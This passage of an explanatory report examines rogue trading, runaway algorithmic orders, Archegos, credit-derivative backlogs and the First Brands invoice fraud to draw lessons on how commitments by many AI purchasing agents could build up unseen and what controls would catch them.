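The amounts became very large only in 2011. The desk was allowed a net exposure of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli took much larger positions in index futures, and as his losses grew, he increased them to try to win the money back. The trial judge put the amount at risk at one point at $11.8 billion (Keith, 2012, *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*). Adoboli eventually lost about $2.3 billion.

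Like Kerviel, he recorded fictitious trades that made his real positions look hedged. For some futures trades, he gave the counterparty only as "internal". The system did not require him to specify which part of UBS this meant, nor did it require a matching entry, so he could record a purchase with no seller. He also entered fictitious fund trades with delayed settlement dates, which postponed the day when money and shares would have to change hands. He recorded some real trades late, which let him manipulate the profits and losses that UBS saw in the meantime.

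The desk's limits did produce warnings when it exceeded them four times between June 23 and July 15, 2011. On one occasion, Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission to exceed the limit, according to *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a statement by the Swiss regulator FINMA. The desk's net revenue had risen from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million by the second quarter of 2011, but its managers did not ask why.

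UBS also found problems by comparing separate records of the same deals, a process called reconciliation. A one-sided futures trade appeared on a daily list of discrepancies from mid-July until August, when Adoboli reversed it. A junior employee had accepted his explanation, and nobody investigated further. The desk had a reputation for recording trades badly, so junior staff expected discrepancies, and the operations division saw its job as helping traders clear them. From June, the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion.

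In August, Adoboli's explanations became harder to believe. He told his managers that he had been too busy to record some fund trades and had entered internal futures instead. They told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate. He also asked the finance department to temporarily leave $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of its figures, and a junior employee did not adequately challenge the requests. On August 24, a risk committee discussed a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs and decided that no money was at risk.

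Some warnings went to the wrong people. A reorganization in April 2011 gave Adoboli a supervisor in New York, but reports on canceled, changed and late fund trades still went to his former supervisor in London. The equivalent report for futures did not work until August 26, and after that it went only to the traders themselves. Another important report did not appear for several months, and nobody noticed. FINMA concluded that the control departments had failed to combine what they knew into an overall picture.

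Adoboli exposed the losses himself on September 14, 2011, when he confessed in an email to a back-office accountant. Colleagues had become suspicious, according to the news site Rappler. The back office's questions may have helped prompt him to confess, but the back office had not uncovered the position. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2012, and he received a seven-year sentence.

### The Sasse syndicate and its fire policies

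The three traders each built up very large positions in a few kinds of contract. A 1970s scandal at Lloyd's of London is closer to the problem of many small commitments. Lloyd's is an insurance market where groups of investors, called syndicates, back the policies. At the time, each investor had unlimited liability for their share of a syndicate's losses. A professional underwriter chose which risks a syndicate insured, and could authorize an outside firm to issue policies in the syndicate's name.

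The syndicate run by the underwriter Frederick Sasse gave this authority to an American firm, Den-Har Underwriters. Den-Har issued large numbers of fire policies, many of them on run-down city buildings, and the claims far exceeded the premiums. Investors who had never seen the policies faced heavy bills. Some refused to pay and sued, and Lloyd's eventually took on much of the cost.

Fire policies are contingent obligations that bring in premiums before any claims, so a dangerous build-up of them can look like a growing business. In a hypothetical case, a firm issues 50 policies a week, each covering one building for up to $100,000 at a premium of $1,000, and sends the syndicate a list every eight weeks. By the time the first list arrives, the syndicate has $400,000 in premiums and could owe up to $40 million on 400 buildings it has never considered.

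Delegation can also make the risks worse. A firm that earns commission on premiums has a reason to issue as many policies as possible if someone else pays the claims. The owners of the most dangerous buildings have the most reason to seek out an insurer that asks few questions, and buildings in the same declining neighborhood may burn for the same reasons. An AI agent earns no commission, but a similar problem could arise. If suppliers learned that a firm's purchasing agent accepted unlimited indemnities, they would have a reason to put one in every contract they offered it.

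### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

The biggest difference between these cases and an ordinary build-up of agents' commitments is that all three traders falsified records. Adding up Kerviel's recorded trades gave a misleading total because many of them were fictitious. If Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents recorded their orders accurately, a simple program could add them up every few minutes and get the correct total. Most agents would also have no reason to cancel a record just before someone checked it. A firm that looked for the total should therefore find it far more easily than Société Générale found Kerviel's position.

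But if a firm never adds up its agents' commitments, the total can stay hidden even though every record is accurate and available. Kerviel needed fictitious trades because his bank measured his net position, but his bank and Leeson's also had information they didn't use. Barings received daily details of Leeson's margin calls, and Société Générale received a daily statement of the deposits on Kerviel's account. Neither trader had to falsify those records to keep his managers from noticing what they meant.

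Even a log that nobody has falsified can be incomplete or wrong. It may leave out what the firm could owe under an indemnity. It may also show one order when the supplier has two, because a confirmation was lost. Asking the supplier which orders it had received would reveal the duplicate, much as contacting the supposed counterparty exposed Kerviel.

Separating duties could help for the same reason. An agent that places orders, records them and checks the deliveries combines the same roles that Leeson did, and its mistakes could carry over from one role to another. Dividing the work between two agents would help less if they had the same weaknesses, as Project Vend's shopkeeper and supervisor did.

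These cases are a poor guide to how much money agents could lose. Leeson's losses roughly quadrupled in two months because he held futures and options whose value could change very quickly, whereas an unwanted order for office chairs costs at most its price plus any fees or penalties. The traders also had personal reasons to keep going, such as bonuses and the hope of recovering their losses. Still, faulty trading software has also built up large positions that nobody intended.

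How staff responded to warnings may be more relevant. At Société Générale and UBS, they usually asked the trader who had caused the problem and accepted the answer. A manager who noticed an unusual order might similarly ask the purchasing agent to explain it. The agent could truthfully reply that prices were rising, the product was needed and the order was within its limit. Without access to the other agents' records, it could not tell the manager that forty-nine of them had just placed the same order.

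## What happens when automated orders multiply faster than people can react?

Kerviel needed 13 working days and many fictitious trades to build his last position. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital acquired positions worth $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, without anyone at the firm intending it or hiding anything. Knight's software followed fixed rules and did not use an AI model, but it very quickly made small commitments in the firm's name that counterparties had no reason to refuse.

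### Knight Capital's 212 orders

The main account of the incident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues.

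The trouble began with an old SMARS feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg feature and reuse its flag, the yes-or-no setting that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

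When the exchange's program started on August 1, seven servers processed the customers' orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously because it no longer counted completed trades. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. Li's experiment with lost confirmations produced duplicate orders in a similar way, though on a far smaller scale.

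SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order, and about 1,500 per second. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each child order would have done little to stop them. Comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it would have revealed the problem, but Knight had no such control.

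Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them later. Its net exposure was therefore about $350 million, but it lost over $460 million. The loss could exceed the net exposure because the two sides involved different companies, so gains on one side did not have to offset losses on the other. Knight's own trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half the trading volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

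### Warnings that could not stop the orders

At about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems began sending a group of employees emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A different group of orders, meant for trading before the market opened, had triggered them. The systems sent 97 of these emails before the 9:30 opening, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

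Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a gross limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block any orders, and the unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, so anyone watching had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

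Knight also had no firm-wide position limit that would automatically block further orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. The firm did know how to build an automatic stop, because one group had strategies that shut down when they exceeded profit and loss limits.

If Knight's $6.65 billion position had built up evenly over 45 minutes, it would have grown by about $2.5 million per second, and a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same share of its position as it actually did, about 7%, it would have lost $7 million. These figures are rough because the real build-up was uneven. Knight's staff contributed to this by accidentally making it worse.

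They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code was still on those servers, so more incoming orders switched on Power Peg there too.

The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the incident. Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data to generate prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not broadly review its defenses against erroneous orders. The settlement included a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). It was the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market.

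### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Citigroup had more automatic controls than Knight when one of its London traders made a typing error on May 2, 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA, described the incident in separate notices in May 2024.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. An external data feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1. The one field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

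The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. It let the trader override most of them at once without scrolling down, and the trader did so. One warning concerned the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value. A final window correctly gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

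The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 orders in the basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by limits the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader canceled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Controls blocked $255 billion, or 57% of the total, before the remaining orders reached the trading algorithm. The algorithm was designed to sell in small portions over the rest of the day, which also limited the damage. When the trader canceled the order about 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. European share indexes fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

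The largest gap was that London limited the size of single orders but not their total. Its system blocked any order for more than $2 billion of one stock, but the 291 orders that got past this and a separate limit on the number of shares still added up to $196 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the value of the whole basket since 2013, and by the time of the incident that limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have canceled every order. Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents exposed the same weakness in a simulation.

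People who were supposed to monitor the trading did not stop it either. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff saw the market falling and called other desks and checked the news to find out why, but they did not at first connect the fall with their own bank. According to the PRA, a second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the basket and followed up four hours later.

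Hundreds of separate alerts had not revealed the mistake, but the trader found it within moments of looking at the total exposure in the bank's risk system. The system should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing rapidly.

### The flash crash

Both incidents above began with a mistake inside one firm. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, programs at many firms drove prices down together, even though they may all have worked as designed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report on the crash by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator.

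Worries about European debt had already pushed American share prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company, widely identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken over five hours to sell.

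High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and total volume rose. The mutual-fund company's program responded by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

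The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, so their trading created almost no new demand. Waiting offers to buy E-Mini contracts fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to about $58 million by 2:45. The price had fallen 3% in four minutes, and it fell another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds.

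At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to rise, even though the mutual-fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

A second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading firms' programs paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data and review the firm's risk. Some firms then offered to buy less, and others left the market entirely. Sell orders that accepted any price traded against placeholder bids, some as low as a penny, that nobody had expected to be used. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges later agreed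 to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### How much did the one large sale explain?

The sale was large, but its size alone probably doesn't explain such a fall. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) uses a formula to estimate how far a sale should move prices, given its size and the market's usual volume and volatility. For Société Générale's sale of Kerviel's positions over three days in 2008, the formula predicts a fall of 10.8%, close to the actual 9.4%. For the flash crash, it predicts 0.6%, but prices fell 5.1%.

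The formula ignores how quickly the seller acts and how fragile the market is, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that unusually rapid selling may have magnified the fall. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) similarly reports that, in a computer model, a crash was less likely when a distressed seller waited longer between orders or placed smaller ones.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Traders normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which keeps prices on different exchanges aligned. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this activity broke down just before the crash and the large seller traded most of its contracts after the breakdown. He and Menkveld estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make it a victim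 of the crash as well as a possible cause. Yueshen writes that the cause is still not understood.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the full record of orders, timed to the millisecond, and found it consistent with the regulators' explanation that the sale and an already nervous market together caused the crash. The US government later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never intended to complete. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash, though they cautioned that nobody could rerun the day to find out.

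### Pausing together and pausing separately

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return and urged other markets to adopt similar systems. It had an interest in saying so, but the regulators' staff also thought the pause had helped. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure. During the crash, reports of trades in a fund that tracked the same index had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling those reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. The labels may have reassured traders that the strange prices were old, so the pause may not have been enough by itself.

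Whatever its exact effect, the exchange's pause stopped everyone in the E-Mini market at once, so nobody could sell while the buyers were away. When trading firms' programs triggered their own built-in pauses, other firms' sell orders kept arriving. Each firm may have been prudent to pause, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. After the crash, regulators and exchanges introduced a five-minute pause across all American markets for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

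A firm that suspends its purchasing agents is less likely to harm anyone else, because its suppliers can usually wait for an order. But the suspension also stops useful actions, such as canceling a subscription before it renews. Blocking new commitments while still allowing cancellations would avoid this problem.

### Which of these failures could happen in ordinary procurement?

Price changes can feed on themselves within seconds only in a fast market that many programs share. In the flash crash, selling lowered the price, the lower price drove buyers away, and the remaining sellers had to accept even less. A firm that buys packaging at a fixed contract price does not face this danger. Something similar could arise if an online supplier's software raised its price almost immediately after every order and the buyer's agents had instructions to buy before prices rose. No known case involving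 purchasing agents has followed this pattern.

The mutual-fund company's program sold more because volume was high, although much of that volume came from traders passing contracts to each other. A purchasing agent might likewise mistake activity for demand, ordering extra stock because a product was selling quickly when the recent buyers were other agents of the same firm. This is conjecture, but the mistake does not require a fast market and could build up over weeks as easily as over minutes.

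Speed is a danger wherever an agent can place orders faster than someone can stop it. The firm in the earlier example, whose 200 agents commit $400,000 over an eight-hour day, would commit $37,500 in 45 minutes. If one of those agents got stuck and placed a $400 order every second, it would place 2,700 orders in the same 45 minutes, worth about $1.1 million.

With physical goods, the ordering would probably slow down because the supplier might run out of stock, refuse further credit or call to ask whether the firm really wanted 2,700 chairs. The firm might also be able to cancel before delivery. Cloud computing has fewer of these checks because the provider can supply the service immediately and the customer has used it by the time anyone objects. Mandiant's runaway accounting agent made more than four paid requests a second. Knight's losses grew on a much larger scale, but both firms lacked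 an automatic stop.

Alerts that cannot stop anything are the easiest of these failures to reproduce in an ordinary company, because they require neither a shared market nor great speed. A purchasing manager who receives hundreds of similar notices a day may dismiss them all, as Citigroup's trader did, and a weekly report can go unread as easily as Knight's emails. Under the same kind of monitoring, unlimited indemnities could build up slowly for months if nobody used the extra time to check them.

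Ordinary buyers also lack some of the protections an exchange provides. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes checks on futures orders, including credit limits, rejection of orders priced far from the market, and pauses when prices move too fast. These apply whether or not a trader's own firm has good controls. A company that buys from 1,000 separate suppliers has no central exchange to detect and halt a flood of orders.

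AI agents may increasingly trade in fast markets too. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's views on AI agents at retail brokerages, citing risks to investors and the market. Agents built on the same model could send thousands of similar orders through those brokerages within seconds.

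## Why can each counterparty see only its own part of an exposure?

A firm can add up its own commitments if it chooses to, but its counterparties usually can't. Each knows its own contracts with the firm and depends on the firm for information about the rest.

Suppose an investment fund has $3 billion of its own money, or equity, and buys $2 billion of the same shares through each of ten brokers, borrowing most of the cost. Each broker asks for a deposit of 15%, or $300 million, to cover losses if the fund cannot pay. To any one broker, this looks very safe because the client has $3 billion and could apparently pay for the whole $2 billion position even if the shares became worthless.

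But the fund holds $20 billion of shares in all, and the ten deposits have used up its equity. If the shares fall by 20%, it loses $4 billion, $1 billion more than it has. The loss at each broker is $400 million, so each is $100 million short after taking its $300 million deposit. Every broker had been relying on the other $2.7 billion of the fund's equity, but the other nine brokers already held that money. In practice, the brokers would probably lose more than $100 million each, because all ten would try to sell the same shares at once.

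### Archegos and its brokers

Archegos Capital Management collapsed in much this way in March 2021. Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, ran it as a family office, a private company that invests a family's wealth. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the findings of an investigation by a committee of its directors.

By 2020, Archegos was placing most of its bets with Credit Suisse through swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank a fee plus any loss. The bank typically buys the shares to cover what it might owe. Archegos held similar swaps with several other banks.

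In 2019, Archegos asked for lower deposits, and Credit Suisse cut its standard deposit rate on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. At the time, the swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset shares that Archegos held through another part of the bank. Within a year they were mostly bets on rising prices, but the bank did not restore the old rate.

The bank also fixed each deposit in dollars at the start of the swap, which typically lasted two years. Suppose Archegos deposited $7.5 million on a $100 million swap and the shares doubled in value. The deposit would now cover only 3.75% of the position, and Archegos could withdraw its $100 million gain. If the shares then fell by 10%, Archegos would owe $20 million. If it could not pay, the bank would be $12.5 million short. Archegos's favorite shares did rise steeply, and by September 2020 its deposits averaged 5.9% of its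 swaps. Credit Suisse had the right to demand more on three days' notice but never used it.

On March 22, 2021, ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced a sale of new shares, and its share price began to fall. Two days later, Tencent Music's shares fell about 20%. Credit Suisse demanded over $2.8 billion from Archegos on March 25, but Archegos had already used up its cash meeting other brokers' demands. That evening, Archegos told its brokers that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity left. Credit Suisse's share of the exposure was about $24 billion, or a fifth.

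A month earlier, Archegos had told Credit Suisse that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare deposits at its brokers. This reassured the bank's credit staff. But other brokers could claim the same money, as with the $2.7 billion in the ten-broker example.

The brokers did not share their positions even after Archegos defaulted. They discussed an orderly sale, but their lawyers agreed to read out a script on every call saying that no broker could disclose what it held. Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura eventually agreed to coordinate their sales, while Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS about $774 million. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported negligible losses.

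### What Credit Suisse saw and tolerated

Credit Suisse could not see Archegos's accounts at other banks, and Archegos refused to answer specific questions about them. The committee thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its true size. In 2024, a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud.

However, two of the bank's analysts worked out the danger from what Archegos did disclose. Archegos had said that its positions at Credit Suisse were typical of its whole portfolio, and that it preferred to spread its purchases across its main brokers. In February 2021, one analyst warned his manager that if a large holding ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". The manager, who had handled the Archegos account as a salesman, did not act on this. Nobody raised the warning when a senior committee reviewed Archegos on March 8.

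Other warnings required no knowledge of other banks. Credit Suisse set a limit on its "potential exposure" to Archegos, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. It also set a limit on how much it could lose in simulated market crashes. Archegos exceeded both limits for months.

| Date | Estimate | Limit | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
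| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200 million | $20 million | Kept the existing deposits |
| July 2020 | Loss of $828 million in a severe crash | $250 million | Discussed new deposit rules but never introduced them |
| August 2020 | Loss of nearly $875 million in a severe crash | $250 million | Switched to a milder scenario, in which the loss was still almost twice the limit |
| February 2021 | Loss of about $1.4 billion in a severe crash | $500 million, raised from $250 million | Asked for $750 million more and accepted $500 million |

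Staff distrusted the estimates of potential exposure because they had become erratic after the bank changed its method in January 2020. This explains some of the delay, but the crash scenarios indicated the same problem.

By March 2021, Archegos had about $20 billion of swap positions with Credit Suisse, while the next-largest client had $5 billion. The bank's revenue from Archegos in 2020 was about $16 million. Credit Suisse had calculated that it would need another $3 billion from Archegos if it applied the rules it already used for Archegos's shares. The manager instead had his team draft easier terms that required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos put off discussing them. The senior committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress. Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of the fund's gains. The contract required those payments, but the bank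 could have demanded new deposits at the same time.

In the same period, Credit Suisse renewed more than $13 billion of swaps for two years, apparently by mistake. Archegos had requested the renewal by email. A junior employee confirmed it before the traders had approved it, while an analyst was telling one of the traders to wait. Another trader then signed off on the day's list, assuming a colleague had checked it. The bank later shortened the swaps to a few weeks, and the renewal did not affect its final loss. An AI agent that handles renewals could make a similar mistake if it treated a counterparty's request as an approved instruction.

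Each bank's partial view made Archegos harder to judge, but Credit Suisse had measured much of the risk it went on to ignore. The extra $3 billion would have covered just over half of its loss. Archegos had also told Credit Suisse that all its other brokers adjusted the deposits they required on swaps as conditions changed. Some of those brokers had the same partial view and lost very little, though Nomura's loss suggests that adjustable deposits were not enough by themselves.

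### Unconfirmed credit derivatives

Credit Suisse at least knew which contracts it had with Archegos. In the early 2000s, credit derivatives dealers sometimes did not know who was on the other side of a contract.

The best-known credit derivative is the credit default swap. The buyer pays a quarterly premium, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if a named company or government defaults on its debt. The seller's contingent obligation usually lasts five years or more. After each trade, the two parties were supposed to confirm its terms in writing.

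GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007), an investigation by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how these confirmations fell behind. At the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than the roughly 130,000 trades they had made that month. About 63% of the unconfirmed trades had been waiting for over 30 days, and 41% for over 90 days.

Many dealers still prepared confirmations by hand and faxed them to the counterparty, which compared the terms with its own records and faxed back a signed copy. Between 2004 and 2005, the average number of trades at a large dealer rose from 644 a week to 1,450, and staff could not keep up.

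Hedge funds added to the backlog by transferring trades to new parties. A fund that wanted to leave a trade early could pay the original dealer a fee or pass its side of the contract to someone else, usually another dealer. The contract required the original dealer's consent in advance, but many funds did not ask for it. Dealers accepted the transfers afterwards because they feared losing business. Often a dealer learned of a transfer only when a premium arrived from a different company, which could take 90 days or more. Transfers made up 13% of trades but 40% of the confirmations more than 30 days old.

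Dealers generally entered their trades in the systems they used to manage risk, so they had not lost track of their overall exposure. But an error could go unnoticed until someone had to pay. Two of the dealers that GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more through such errors, amounts they considered immaterial. However, the backlog was never severely tested, because only seven American borrowers named in these contracts had defaulted since 2005.

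No dealer could stop the transfers on its own, because its customers could go to a less demanding rival. No regulator supervised all 14 dealers or knew the size of the total backlog. In September 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the dealers together with their regulators from several countries. The dealers agreed to set targets for clearing the backlog, confirm more trades electronically and require consent before a transfer. They also sent monthly figures to an outside company, which combined them for the regulators. By the end of October 2006, the backlog had fallen by 76% to 37,306 trades, and the number of trades more than 30 days old had fallen by 94% to about 5,500.

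Long Finance's *Derivative Processing Counts* reports that trading surged again in 2007, from about 150,000 deals a month to over 400,000, and that confirmations more than 30 days old rose to just under 30,000. That was about 7% of a month's trades, compared with 75% in September 2005, so the new system coped with growth much better than the old one had.

AI agents could exchange confirmations in seconds, removing the delay caused by faxes, but they might still have trouble when contracts are transferred. If a supplier passed a contract to another company without telling the buyer, the buyer's agent might first learn of the transfer from an unfamiliar invoice. The agent might reject the invoice as fraudulent or, worse, pay the wrong company.

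### Why hidden contracts encourage risk-taking

A company may take more risk if its counterparties cannot see its other contracts. Suppose a company with $10 million sells a guarantee that pays $10 million if a certain factory closes, which has a 5% chance of happening. The buyer pays $500,000, which is the average payout if the company can honor the guarantee in full, so the company breaks even on average.

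The company then sells the same guarantee to nine other buyers, none of whom knows about the others. It has now collected $5 million and has $15 million in all. If the factory closes, the company owes $100 million, so each buyer receives only $1.5 million. The company's owners cannot lose more than the $10 million they started with, so their average gain is:

**(95% × $5 million) − (5% × $10 million) = $4.25 million**

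That gain comes entirely from the buyers, who paid for much better protection than they got.

*Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014) presents a mathematical model of financial markets in which parties cannot see each other's positions. In the model, they take on too much risk of default because each new contract makes earlier counterparties less likely to be paid in full, and its price does not include that cost. The result is inefficient, meaning that a different arrangement could make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

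In the model, the problem disappears if a central clearing system lets everyone see the positions, or if an exchange observes every trade and sets prices competitively. If all ten buyers in the factory example had known about each other before agreeing on a price, each would have paid only about $53,000, and the company would have gained nothing on average by selling too many guarantees. A buyer who has already paid $500,000 gains little from learning about the other nine guarantees, unless the contract allows the buyer to object or get money back.

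Deposits reduce the problem but generally do not solve it, according to *Counterparty Risk Externality*. The ten brokers at the start of this section all held deposits and still lost money, because none of them took the fund's total borrowing into account when setting the deposit it required.

If each of the 900 indemnities in the earlier example went to a different supplier, no supplier would see the $45 million total. A shared record of agents' deals could show them the total, if anyone kept one. Firms would have good reasons to resist publishing every contract, since rivals could learn their prices and suppliers, but a record that showed only the total might be enough to warn a supplier.

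### First Brands and its invoices

The same lack of information can hurt lenders to an ordinary manufacturer. First Brands, an American company that sold brakes, filters and windshield wipers, filed for bankruptcy on September 28, 2025. It reported about $5 billion in annual sales but had over $9 billion in liabilities and only $12 million in its corporate bank accounts.

First Brands relied on factoring, which means selling unpaid invoices for immediate cash. Suppose a retailer owes the company $1 million. A finance firm might pay $900,000 for the invoice now and collect the $1 million later. If the company sells the same invoice to two finance firms, it receives $1.8 million, but the retailer still pays only $1 million. Each finance firm has an invoice that looks valid and may not notice the problem until its money fails to arrive.

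In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), the Justice Department says this happened at First Brands. Prosecutors accuse the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward of directing employees to sell fake, inflated and already pledged invoices. They also allege that other companies owned by Patrick James borrowed from at least three lenders against goods that First Brands had already pledged to its main lenders. These loans did not appear on First Brands' balance sheet, and the brothers allegedly made the money look like payments from customers.

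First Brands' main lenders had routinely asked for its financial statements and received them. If the allegations are true, asking the borrower was not enough, because the borrower controlled the only complete account of its debts. The company's attempts to refinance or find a buyer failed in 2025 when it could not provide the financial information that lenders and buyers wanted.

The brothers have pleaded not guilty. The strongest evidence against the company comes from Peter Brumbergs, a former executive who pleaded guilty in January 2026. He told a judge that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and pledged the same collateral twice, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). His plea supports the claim that lenders received false information, but it does not establish that the brothers directed the fraud. He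 is also cooperating with prosecutors, so he has a reason to support their case.

A bankruptcy judge approved an examiner to investigate the fraud allegations, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. In August 2026, the company proposed to pay some creditors from the proceeds of future lawsuits. The judge found the plan unworkable and ordered a liquidation, according to Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*. Creditors learned about the other claims after the collapse, too late to use that information when deciding whether to lend.

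The alleged fraud at First Brands was deliberate, but two finance agents could sell the same invoice by accident if both checked it at the same moment. The agents in Khan's experiment overspent a shared budget in the same way. No known case involves agents selling an invoice twice.

### How one default reaches other firms

A company can also lose money through a debt between two other companies. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) provides a standard way to calculate these losses. Its model has three main rules: a firm cannot pay more than it has, its owners get nothing until it has paid its debts in full, and a firm that cannot pay in full pays all its creditors the same fraction of what it owes them.

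What a firm can pay is hard to calculate because it depends on what others pay it. One way is to assume at first that every firm pays in full, then look for firms that cannot. Their creditors receive less, which may cause some of those creditors to default too. The calculation continues until the payments no longer change.

The table shows the result for three invented firms. Firm A has $60 million and owes $100 million, so it pays 60 cents on the dollar.

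| Firm | Own cash | Debts | Receives | Pays | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $80 million to B and $20 million to C | $0 | $60 million | $0 |
| B | $20 million | $90 million to C | $48 million | $68 million | $0 |
| C | $30 million | $100 million to outside lenders | $80 million | $100 million | $10 million |

If A had paid in full, B would have had $10 million left after paying its debts, and C would have had $40 million. Instead, B defaults because it receives $32 million less from A. C has enough money to survive its loss.

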